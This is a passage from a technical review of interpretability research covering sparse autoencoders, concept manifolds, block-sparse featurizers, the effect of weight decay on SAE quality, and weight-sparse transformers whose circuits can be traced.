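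This shows that the model uses these regions, but it is weaker evidence for a curve. Moving from Wednesday to Thursday could change the probabilities just as smoothly if each day had its own direction. Temperatures and colours are better evidence because they have values in between. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they still treat it as a working assumption that these shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

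### Landmarks and regions in DINOv2

The largest vision study is *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 latents on the image encoder DINOv2, which turns each image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers. With an average of eight active latents per vector, the SAE explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

Many of the latents made sense. Those that mattered most for outlining objects fired along the objects' borders, and those that mattered for judging depth responded to converging lines, shadows or changes in texture. Some latents used in classification were stranger. They fired everywhere except on the object, but stopped firing when the researchers removed the object from the picture. An auditor who looked only at where such a latent fired would probably label it "background".

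Other results did not fit well with a picture of many nearly perpendicular directions. More pairs of latents had very similar directions than in a random dictionary, and the dictionary was weighted heavily towards some dimensions. Three latents fired almost everywhere and encoded each image patch's position. By the final layers, position lay on a smooth two-dimensional sheet. Some of the similarity between latents may come from the SAE, since an archetypal SAE must build its directions from averages of real activations. The sheet is harder to attribute to the SAE, because the researchers found it with linear decoders.

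The Minkowski representation hypothesis is a different account. On this account, an activation is a sum of a few points, each in its own region, and the corners of a region are landmarks that stand for concepts. The activation for an image patch showing a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region of animals, one near "brown" in a region of colours and one near "fluffy" in a region of textures. How much of a concept is present depends on how close the point is to its landmark, so pushing an activation beyond the landmark adds no more of the concept.

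Attention, the transformer operation that mixes information between patches, is a possible mechanism. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, so its output lies in the region between them. The layer then adds the heads' outputs. This argument covers only the attention layer's output, and a transformer's activations also contain contributions from other components.

Fel and colleagues call their empirical evidence preliminary. In one test, about ten landmarks per image reconstructed its activations at least as well as the SAE did. This is less impressive if the landmarks change from image to image, because the SAE has to use the same dictionary for every image.

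If the hypothesis is right, a network's activations alone may not be enough to identify its concepts, and a better SAE can't solve this problem. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives a combined region, and different sets of regions can give the same result. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles. An analyst who had only the activations couldn't tell whether the network had three concepts with two extremes each or two concepts with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues suggest using signals from inside the network, such as the output of each attention head, to decide between them.

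### Each encoder finds the shapes it assumes

Each type of SAE suits only certain arrangements of concepts. Hindupur and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which they describe as a projection. The encoder computes one number for each latent, then replaces this list of numbers with the nearest list in a permitted set. ReLU turns (0.9, 0.4, −0.3) into (0.9, 0.4, 0), the nearest list without negative numbers. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest number, which gives (0.9, 0, 0).

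The permitted set determines the shape of the region in which a latent can fire, so a ReLU latent can fire only on one side of a flat boundary. If a driving model stored speed along a line, a ReLU latent could pick out high speeds but not moderate ones, because any region that included the moderate speeds would also include all slower speeds or all faster ones.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. They scored each latent with F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the concept's cases in which it fires. ReLU latents reached a perfect score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate.

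A second test used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK brought the error on a cluster below 20 percent only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster spanned. The ReLU SAE kept the error below 20 percent on nearly all the clusters because it could use more latents for those that spanned more dimensions.

Their own design, SpaDE, measures the squared distance from an activation to each of a set of learned prototypes. It multiplies the distances by a negative constant, so the nearest prototype gets the highest number, and then replaces the resulting list with the closest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For example, (0.9, 0.4, −0.3) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0). The number of active latents can vary, and a latent can fire in a small region surrounded by others. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first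 test. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of photograph, its best latents were also the most specific, with perfect scores for a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps.

These results support the general argument better than they support SpaDE. Hindupur and colleagues designed the clusters to violate the other encoders' assumptions, and the clusters suited SpaDE's assumption that distance separates concepts. They acknowledge that the concepts were also mutually exclusive. A street scene, by contrast, contains many concepts at once. On the heading circle, SpaDE would place prototypes around the edge and divide the concept into pieces, much as the other SAEs do.

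### How SAEs divide up a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on the manifold. The group has no more latents than the manifold spans dimensions.
- In shattering, separate latents cover separate parts, as when 36 latents each cover ten degrees of heading.
- In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold.

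Capture is provably possible under a coherence limit like the one for sparse codes, but the proof assumes an ideal decoder instead of an SAE's single pass. The definition of capture is also strict. A circle that represents heading and is centred on zero spans two dimensions, but an SAE needs three latents to cover it because latent strengths can't be negative.

To see which of these happens, the researchers built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 known shapes, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips. TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active. They shattered the shapes with fewer active latents and diluted them with more.

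The researchers found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions, so the strict definition of capture doesn't account for the result. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives temperature as an example. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the curve, and another, for extreme heat, fires at the other.

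Dilution is not always a fault. Along the curve for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others responded to the decade. The model may really use these two features to build its representation of a year, in which case the SAE has found something that a plot of the curve would not show.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that manifolds explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. But two SAEs can divide a curve differently and still match. If each had eight latents around the heading circle, and one set was rotated by half a step, each latent would still have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart, well above the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. The explanation works better when the curve is divided very coarsely, or when a surface spans many dimensions.

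If an SAE has split a concept, an analyst can try to put the pieces back together. The method that Bhalla and colleagues propose records only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fits the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

Each hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires on its own. Each Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j affect each other after accounting for the other latents. It is positive for latents that fire together, as in capture, and negative for latents that exclude each other, as in shattering. The method then groups latents with strongly positive or strongly negative Jᵢⱼ.

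On nine latents from three known manifolds, the method clearly separated the groups. A simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does also separated them, but the cosine between dictionary directions did not. On a full SAE, the method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Two latents can be strongly linked without representing parts of the same concept, though. In a driving model, latents for "motorway" and "car park" might be as mutually exclusive as latents for two different headings. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

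### Making the block the unit

The more direct solution is to learn the groups during training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this with block-sparse featurizers, which apply an old idea from signal processing to network activations. The method resembles a TopK SAE whose dictionary comes in blocks of b directions:

1. The encoder computes b numbers for each block, which can be positive or negative.
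2. It measures the length of each block's list, √(z₁² + z₂² + …), and keeps the k longest. It sets every number in the other blocks to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the surviving numbers by their directions and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

If a block represents a car's heading θ as z = (cos θ, sin θ), its length is 1 at every angle, so the same block is active whichever way the car points. The length shows that the concept is present, and the position within the block shows its value. Because blocks are selected by length, the choice of axes inside a block doesn't affect which blocks survive.

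This is the simplest of three versions. The second makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode. The third replaces the fixed k with a penalty that shortens every block and removes those whose length reaches zero. For example, shortening (0.6, 0.8) by a fifth gives (0.48, 0.64), which weakens the concept without changing the heading.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested their method on artificial sums of known shapes. A single block typically recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variation that a shape contributed, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. For each shape, the SAE could use its best latents, as many as a block has directions. But the data exactly followed the model that blocks assume, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumption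 is true.

On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the team tested whether concepts are better described by blocks of several directions than by single directions. Larger blocks always rebuild activations better, so explained variance can't show which size is right. The team instead counted the bits needed to describe an activation, including the remaining error. Some of those bits identify which blocks or directions are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity level the team tried, and the best size was usually two to four directions.

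Blocks also used only about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. This conclusion may be too strong, because the training loss also rewards a block for combining separate features that often occur together. A block containing "cyclist" and "cycle lane" would take up one of the k places instead of two, and an analyst could mistake it for one concept with several dimensions.

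The curve detectors in Inception v1 provide a better test, since researchers had already studied them closely. Individual neurons, and later SAE latents, each responded to curves at a narrow range of angles, but one block stayed active at every angle. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's main component went round once, a second twice and a third three times. Together they accounted for 89 percent of the block's variation. The second component explains why some neurons respond equally to curves that point in opposite directions. It also shows that representing even an angle can take more than the two dimensions in the heading example.

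In another experiment, the team rendered 12 objects under a moving sun and searched for blocks that tracked the lighting. One block tracked the brightness of the sunlight on all 12 objects, and another tracked the amount of shadow. The brightness result supports the claim that the model represents lighting separately from objects. It is weaker evidence for using blocks instead of single latents, because the block encoded brightness in its length, a single number that one latent could also have encoded.

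Researchers can also use blocks to control what a network produces. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving through a "pretzel" block produced pretzels with different twists and knots. The demonstrations are qualitative, but they suggest that the network uses the positions within a block.

### The cost of reading a block

A block needs a label for its concept and an explanation of how positions within it differ, whereas a latent needs only one label. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the strengths to match gives the same reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore plot each block along its principal components and colour the image patches by position.

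This won't always determine the axes. If a car spends equal time on every heading, the circle varies equally in all directions, so principal components can't identify which direction is north. An auditor would need drives with known headings to calibrate the block. An automated test that writes one description for each latent would also need to change, because "heading" correctly describes the block but doesn't predict its values in a given scene.

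An auditor also has to decide how accurate the reconstruction must be. When Fel and colleagues gradually coarsened DINOv3's activations, performance at classifying and outlining objects barely dropped until explained variance fell to about 80 percent. For judging depth, keeping 95 percent of the original accuracy required explained variance of about 90 percent. The DINOv2 dictionary explained more than 88 percent of the variance, which might be slightly too little for depth, although the 88 and 90 percent figures come from different models and different kinds of error.

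Driving adds another difficulty because a car receives video, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would work poorly for video and language. Fel, Kowal and Byun make a similar point about robot-control models, whose activations follow a path through time.

### A 3D model with striped features

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that a network stored position in space, a continuous quantity, in discrete steps. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on Dora-VAE, a model that compresses 3D objects and rebuilds them. Most latents fired in stripes along one axis, so each marked a region or a set of regions, even though three numbers would be enough to give a point's position.

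The team then gradually removed latents from 53,000 objects, in 848,000 separate ablations. The error typically changed little at first, then rose sharply and levelled off. The rise was sharpest for the latents that mattered most. As one latent faded, parts of an object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding there. Replacing one position latent with another moved parts to a new region without changing their shape.

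The stripes alone are weak evidence that the network's features are discrete, because an SAE produces similar regions when it divides a continuous curve. The stripes may also come from the input, because Dora-VAE encodes point coordinates before processing them, and such encodings usually consist of waves that repeat along each axis.

The ablations are more persuasive, but a continuous concept can also change abruptly under ablation. Suppose a car's heading is 10 degrees and the nearest latent points to 0. Removing half of that latent's contribution turns the stored heading to about 19 degrees, and removing the rest turns it to 90. Most of the change comes near the end of the ablation, even though headings vary continuously. This doesn't explain why the error in Dora-VAE levelled off again, but the model's output might, because it predicts whether each point lies inside the object, which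 is close to a yes-or-no answer.

Miao and colleagues studied one model and call for tests on others. A direct test of whether the network's concepts are discrete would move a real object slightly and check whether the network's activations change smoothly or jump. Until someone runs that test, the study shows only that SAE latents can look discrete.

### What is left of sparsity

Block-sparse featurizers still assume that only a few concepts are active at once, but they drop the assumption that each concept has a single direction. The curve detectors in particular suggest that dropping it is justified. Refuting sparsity itself would require showing that an activation combines many concepts at once, whatever shape each concept takes, and none of these studies shows that.

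The evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana co-wrote the DINOv2 study, the work on encoders as projections, the study of manifolds in Llama and the paper on blocks. Engels's finding that days and months are represented in circles is separate support, but it comes from language models.

Blocks make dense features easier to read but not sparse, since a heading block would still be active in every frame. An auditor who finds dozens of narrow latents for headings, or a few that are always active, should check whether they together represent one continuous quantity before concluding that the network is hard to interpret.

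## How training choices change whether sparse methods work

Most studies of SAEs take a trained network and vary the SAE. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, the traffic-sign study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared 64 networks trained with different settings. All were ViT-Tiny models, a small standard vision transformer with about 6 million weights. Of the settings varied, weight decay, which penalizes large weights, affected the SAEs most.

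### A broad sweep and a matched one

The sweep over training settings is correlational, and a setting's apparent importance depends on how widely the researchers varied it. For example, a weight decay that ranged over a factor of a thousand would probably outrank a learning rate that only doubled. The study's abstract doesn't list the other settings or their ranges, so the finding that weight decay is dominant applies only to the settings and ranges the team tested.

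In the same sweep, higher monosemanticity and fewer dead latents were correlated with better loss recovery in deep layers. This is encouraging because these scores often don't improve together. But all three are outcomes of the same training runs, and weight decay may have changed all three without any of them affecting the others.

Weight decay can change loss recovery without changing a network's features. Suppose an SAE's reconstructions make a classifier misclassify 5 percent of signs, with a loss of 4 on each. Zeroing the layer makes the classifier assign equal probability to all 43 signs, for a loss of 3.76. If the original loss is near zero, recovery is (3.76 − 0.20) / 3.76, or about 95 percent. Doubling the classifier's final weights would leave the same signs misclassified, but the loss on each would rise to about 8 and recovery would drop to about 89 percent. Networks trained with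 little weight decay tend to have larger weights, which could explain part of the correlation.

The matched sweep, which revealed the threshold near 0.01, is stronger evidence because it isolates weight decay. Weight decay below that value therefore probably causes the SAEs to reuse a few latents, at least in these networks. The researchers suggest that representation geometry explains this, but the sweep did not manipulate geometry directly.

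Sharp thresholds in SAE scores sometimes disappear with more training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an example in the language model Pythia-410M, where the stability of an SAE's directions seemed to depend on the size of the dictionary relative to the effective dimension of the activations. After enough training, dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times that dimension all scored between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random baseline. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE has trained for long enough. In a small arithmetic transformer, it stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity score for the directions kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Training the traffic-sign SAEs for much longer would show whether their collapse below 0.01 is permanent.

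### Were the networks equally accurate?

The abstract gives no accuracies for the networks on either side of the threshold. The study therefore doesn't establish that sparse decomposition can fail on an accurate network, the claim that would matter most to an auditor. If the networks below 0.01 read signs badly, the simpler explanation for the failure is that they learned less.

Results from other networks make either answer plausible. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that extremely small weight decay values had no significant effect on a language model's loss on unseen text. But *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) found that whether transformers memorised arithmetic examples or learned to generalise depended on weight decay. If the traffic-sign networks with weight decay below 0.01 had memorised their training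 images, an ordinary accuracy test would already have revealed the problem.

In *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation*, Kim trained networks with five regularisation methods, using 20 seeds for each. After tuning, every method succeeded at the task in every run and generalised after a similar number of epochs. But the methods differed in condition number, which is the ratio of the most a matrix stretches any direction to the least. The condition number was about 1.35 for the best method, 72 for ordinary training and over 335 for the worst.

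For comparison, the matrix B in the earlier sign-and-car example has a condition number of about 20, which was enough to bring two perpendicular features within six degrees of each other. Training methods can therefore succeed equally well and still differ in geometry in ways that could defeat an SAE. Kim recommends the best-conditioned method for interpretability research, but the abstract reports no SAE results to support this. In the abstract, Kim also calls the link between condition number and generalisation statistically significant, although the p-value of 0.065 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

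### What weight decay does at each update

In AdamW, the optimiser that Han and colleagues used, each update shrinks a weight and also applies the step that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight × (1 − learning rate × weight decay) − gradient step

A weight shrinks toward zero unless the loss depends on it, in which case the gradient keeps restoring it. The table shows how much of a weight remains after it stops affecting the loss, if the learning rate stays at 0.001.

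| Weight decay | After 30,000 updates | After 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | almost nothing |

A weight decay of 0.01 in the longer run has the same effect as 0.1 in the shorter one, so the threshold in the traffic-sign study would probably move if the learning rate or the length of training changed. Similarly, among the weight decays Han and colleagues tried, 0.5 to 1.0 gave the lowest loss for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while 0.1 was best for a model trained on 140.

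### From smaller weights to different activations

There are several ways smaller weights might produce activations that an SAE can decompose. For most of these, experiments support the claim that weight decay causes some change in the network, but it is conjecture that this change leads to a better SAE.

Training choices can affect whether sparse methods work by changing superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy network to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions. With large weight decay, the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. With small weight decay, or with a term that pushed each feature's weights towards length one, it kept nearly all of them in overlapping directions.

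An SAE might work better above the threshold because the network had discarded its rare features. That would be a problem for an auditor, since a rare hazard could be among them. The toy networks with less superposition also had higher losses.

This may not explain the traffic-sign result. The toy network changed smoothly with weight decay, whereas the traffic-sign study reports a sharp threshold. The toy features were also independent, and in the earlier experiment on words from Wikipedia, where features were correlated, weight decay produced more clusters of overlapping directions.

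Training with weight decay can also reduce the rank of a network's weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions they can carry. Transformers often multiply two learned matrices, such as the query and key matrices that determine which patches attend to which. If two numbers a and b must have the product c, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|c|. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, so applying it to both factors acts like a penalty on the absolute size of their product. Like the L1 penalty in an SAE, this can push weak directions all the way to zero. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, showed mathematically that deep networks are biased towards low rank at the points where training with weight decay settles.

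Han and colleagues found that in language models, a weight decay of 1.0 cut the rank of the query-key product roughly in half, but at the usual default of 0.1 the attention matrices stayed close to full rank. Lower rank is therefore unlikely to explain a change in the traffic-sign networks at 0.01, unless their other settings made weight decay act much more strongly. Low-rank weights also don't guarantee low-dimensional activations, because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input.

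Weight decay may also make features easier to extract from a model's activations with a linear classifier. Han and colleagues trained such classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the sentiment and topic of texts. Probe accuracy generally rose with weight decay at every layer, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. For one model, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss only slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning.

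However, a linear probe can use every dimension, so its accuracy is weak evidence about sparsity. Multiplying the activations by B would not change the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, but it would make the SAE's task much harder.

The mechanism that best matches the symptoms starts with a constant offset in the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives an example in which one dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets about 10 added to its pre-activation and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 never fires. Only latents with a weight near zero on that dimension fire on some inputs and not others.

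Let r be the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a ReLU SAE checked on 100,000 activations before training, Simon and colleagues derive

share of latents dead at the start ≈ Φ(−4.26 / r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives almost no dead latents at r = 1, about 20 percent at r = 5 and 39 percent at r = 15. TopK SAEs do worse, because the few latents best aligned with the offset win the competition on every input. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives about 98 percent at r = 15.

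Across 454 combinations of models and layers, r had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that were dead at the start under TopK. Subtracting the average activation before training cut that share from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Without that step, training was slow to revive dead latents because the SAE's bias had to learn the offset first.

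A large offset would make an SAE keep reusing a few latents, and the traffic-sign researchers saw this reuse when weight decay was below 0.01. It is only a conjecture that low weight decay leads to a large offset. The conjecture is plausible because nothing else in ordinary training directly discourages a large offset, though many training recipes exempt bias terms from weight decay. An easy test would be to centre the activations and retrain the SAEs. If the SAEs used diverse latents again, the problem would be their starting point, and the network might be perfectly decomposable.

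*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson et al., 2024) showed that weight decay also balances how fast weights rotate in different layers. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) analysed how it alters which of many possible solutions training tends to reach. Both effects could change activations, but it is conjecture that either affects SAE quality.

### Arranging neurons on a sheet

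A more direct way to shape a network is to add a term to its loss. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, did this with a topographic loss, inspired by the way neighbouring brain cells often respond to similar things. They placed 384 units on a 16 × 24 grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours:

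topographic loss = α × (sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over neighbouring units i and j)

They trained 12-layer vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs, with three seeds for each value of α. To test for concentrated circuits, they found the 16 units that responded most to a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into an image of another class. They divided the resulting change in the first class's score by the change from copying 16 random units.

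| α | Accuracy | Effect relative to random units | Neuron monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 0.235 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 0.236 |

In the middle row (α = 0.1), the network was as accurate as the ordinary one, but its strongest units had more influence. The monosemanticity score measures how unevenly a neuron responds across the 100 classes, so it could miss neurons that specialise in textures or parts, as Ranka and colleagues acknowledge.

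The topographic explanation is less convincing than the effect itself. The team chose the 16 units by response strength, not location. At α = 0.1 these units were no closer together than in the ordinary network, and at α = 1.0 they were only 6 percent closer. The small p-values were also calculated by treating 60 combinations of class and seed as independent, although each row comes from only three networks. When the team compared networks instead, the p-value for α = 1.0 was 0.082.

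Ranka and colleagues also report that strong topographic pressure reduced superposition, based on the SAEs using 11 percent fewer latents per input. This is weak evidence because accuracy also fell, and differences in accuracy accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the number of active latents across the nine networks. The SAEs were also hardly sparse, averaging between 1,134 and 1,306 active latents, depending on α. The paper describes them as TopK SAEs with k set at 32, which allows at most 32 active latents, so either the description or the count must be wrong.

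The share of dead latents rose from 0.2 to 3.8 percent in the study by Ranka and colleagues, who interpret the rise as a sign of more specialised representations. In the traffic-sign study, however, fewer dead latents went with better results. A change in the number of dead latents can't support a conclusion about the network unless we know why they died.

### Regularising the SAE instead

Weight decay on the network changes the activations that an auditor has to explain, whereas a penalty on the SAE's weights changes only the explanation. The penalty can make that explanation more reliable, but it can't make the network more interpretable.

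Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a squared penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The share of live latents that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose proportionally less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

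Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards the concept in the latent's description. The success rate rose from 6.3 percent without the penalty to 13.0 percent with it, counting only latents with valid descriptions. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had valid descriptions, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the rest counted as failures, the penalised SAE would score 8.0 percent, and chance could explain the difference. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the penalised SAE's smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

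Other changes to SAE training reduce dead latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that constraining the SAE's optimisation cut their share from about 20 percent to near zero in ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, trained on two language models. The language models themselves didn't change, so a high share of dead latents doesn't show that a network lacks sparse features.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, directly changed latent activations to move clusters of them apart. Reconstruction improved, which they interpret as a causal effect of separation. However, they chose the changes to reduce a loss that already included reconstruction error, so reconstruction was likely to improve even if separation had no effect.

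### When features form

If weight decay affects features, it would help to know when they form during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on each layer of a vision transformer at many points during training. To follow a latent, they compared how it ranked the same images at different layers and times. They did this with both the original SAE and a newly trained one, and kept whichever gave the better match.

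Features often moved between layers early in training, more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones. Deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than shallow ones. Dataset size had little effect on most of these measures.

The method can make features look more persistent than they are, because it searches for the best match among many latents and counts a feature as present wherever the similarity exceeds half of that feature's own second-highest score. Even a feature with only weak matches can therefore appear to persist. The broad pattern is more believable than the path it traces for any single feature.

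This offers a way to investigate the traffic-sign threshold. Weight decay acts slowly, as the table of shrinking weights shows, while most movement between layers happens early in training. Researchers could train matched networks with weight decay above and below 0.01 and apply SAEs throughout training to see whether, with little weight decay, diverse features never form or form and then disappear.

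The training task also matters. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied how image encoders store the geometry of a scene, by training linear probes and analysing their weights to find the directions that carried the information. A linear readout could extract the geometry efficiently from DINOv2. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, tended to spread it out, so a readout needed more of the surrounding image.

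### From sign classifiers to driving networks

Training settings probably affect SAEs on large driving networks too, but the value 0.01 almost certainly doesn't apply to them. It depends on at least the learning rate and the number of updates, both of which change with scale. Ordinary training may also already use higher values. Language models are commonly trained with 0.1, and Ranka and colleagues used 0.05 for their vision transformers.

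Large vision networks contain features that SAEs can find. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 of these features, from simple patterns to whole concepts, across all layers of vision transformers. But SAEs can still have trouble with large networks. DINOv3 had one of the highest shares of dead latents among the models that Simon and colleagues tested, until they centred its activations.

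Results can also change between models much closer in size than ViT-Tiny and a driving network. When Ranka and colleagues repeated their experiment on a four-layer transformer, the strongest units never had more than 1.42 times the effect of random ones. They used only one seed per setting and changed several things at once, so they can't tell whether depth was responsible.

Traffic-sign classifiers and driving networks differ even more in their tasks than in their sizes. A traffic-sign classifier usually receives one cropped sign and assigns it a label. A driving network has to track many objects at once and produce continuous outputs such as steering, so it has more features to store and more of them are active together. Many driving networks also start from an encoder that someone else trained with its own objective and weight decay, and fine-tuning may not undo the geometry that this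 training produced.

For a first look, a developer of self-driving systems could test the claim with two networks that differ only in weight decay, training a few seeds of each, instead of training 64 networks. The developer would have to confirm that the two drive equally well, including in rare scenes, then centre the activations and train the SAEs until their latents stopped changing. If one network still gave much poorer latents, it would be a direct example of a network that drives well but is hard to break down into sparse features.

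## Networks built to be sparse, and what they give up

A developer could constrain a network to be readable instead of hoping that ordinary training makes it so. The usual worry is that such a network would be less accurate, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people often assume this trade-off without showing that it exists. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, made the claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and criminal records. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American courts use.

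Rudin also argued more generally that when many models fit the data equally well (the Rashomon effect), an interpretable one may be among them. But we can't tell from this argument how hard such a model is to find, or how much computation it needs to run. The argument also applies less well to images than to tables, because a single pixel means almost nothing and the model has to construct its own features. Rudin included vision in her argument, pointing to networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, but her evidence that simple models are enough comes mostly from tables.

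### Training with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with most of the weights set to exactly zero. This method limits the number of connections in the model rather than the number of active latents, which is what an SAE limits.

Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read every entry, or channel, of that list. If a neuron can read only a few channels, spreading one concept over many of them uses up scarce connections, so training should favour keeping the concept in one place. The training works as follows:

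1. The optimiser, AdamW, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training code keeps the largest weights, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. The share of weights that survive starts at 100 percent and falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.
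4. The model also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

The network has one dense part, a table of how strongly each token (a word or fragment of code) predicts each possible next token. The team added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store common pairs. With 2,048 possible tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning.

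Gao and colleagues find the part of the model that performs a task by pruning the model. They give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. The target loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the correct answer. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights (edges) that connect them form the circuit.

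### How one model closes a string

A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has to close with the same kind. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons near the start of the model read the opening mark. One, a quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
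2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, which determines how much attention each token gets, and the classifier as its value, which is the information the head copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends mostly to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

For example, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and 19 other tokens each get 0. The opening mark then receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19) of the attention, or about 89 percent. If the classifier outputs +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is 0.89 or −0.89, which is enough to choose correctly.

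The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. A person might therefore be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. This circuit is unusually clean, though. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a researcher-day on each. The channels in a circuit that counts nested brackets had 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the team's description omitted further components with another 1,217 edges.

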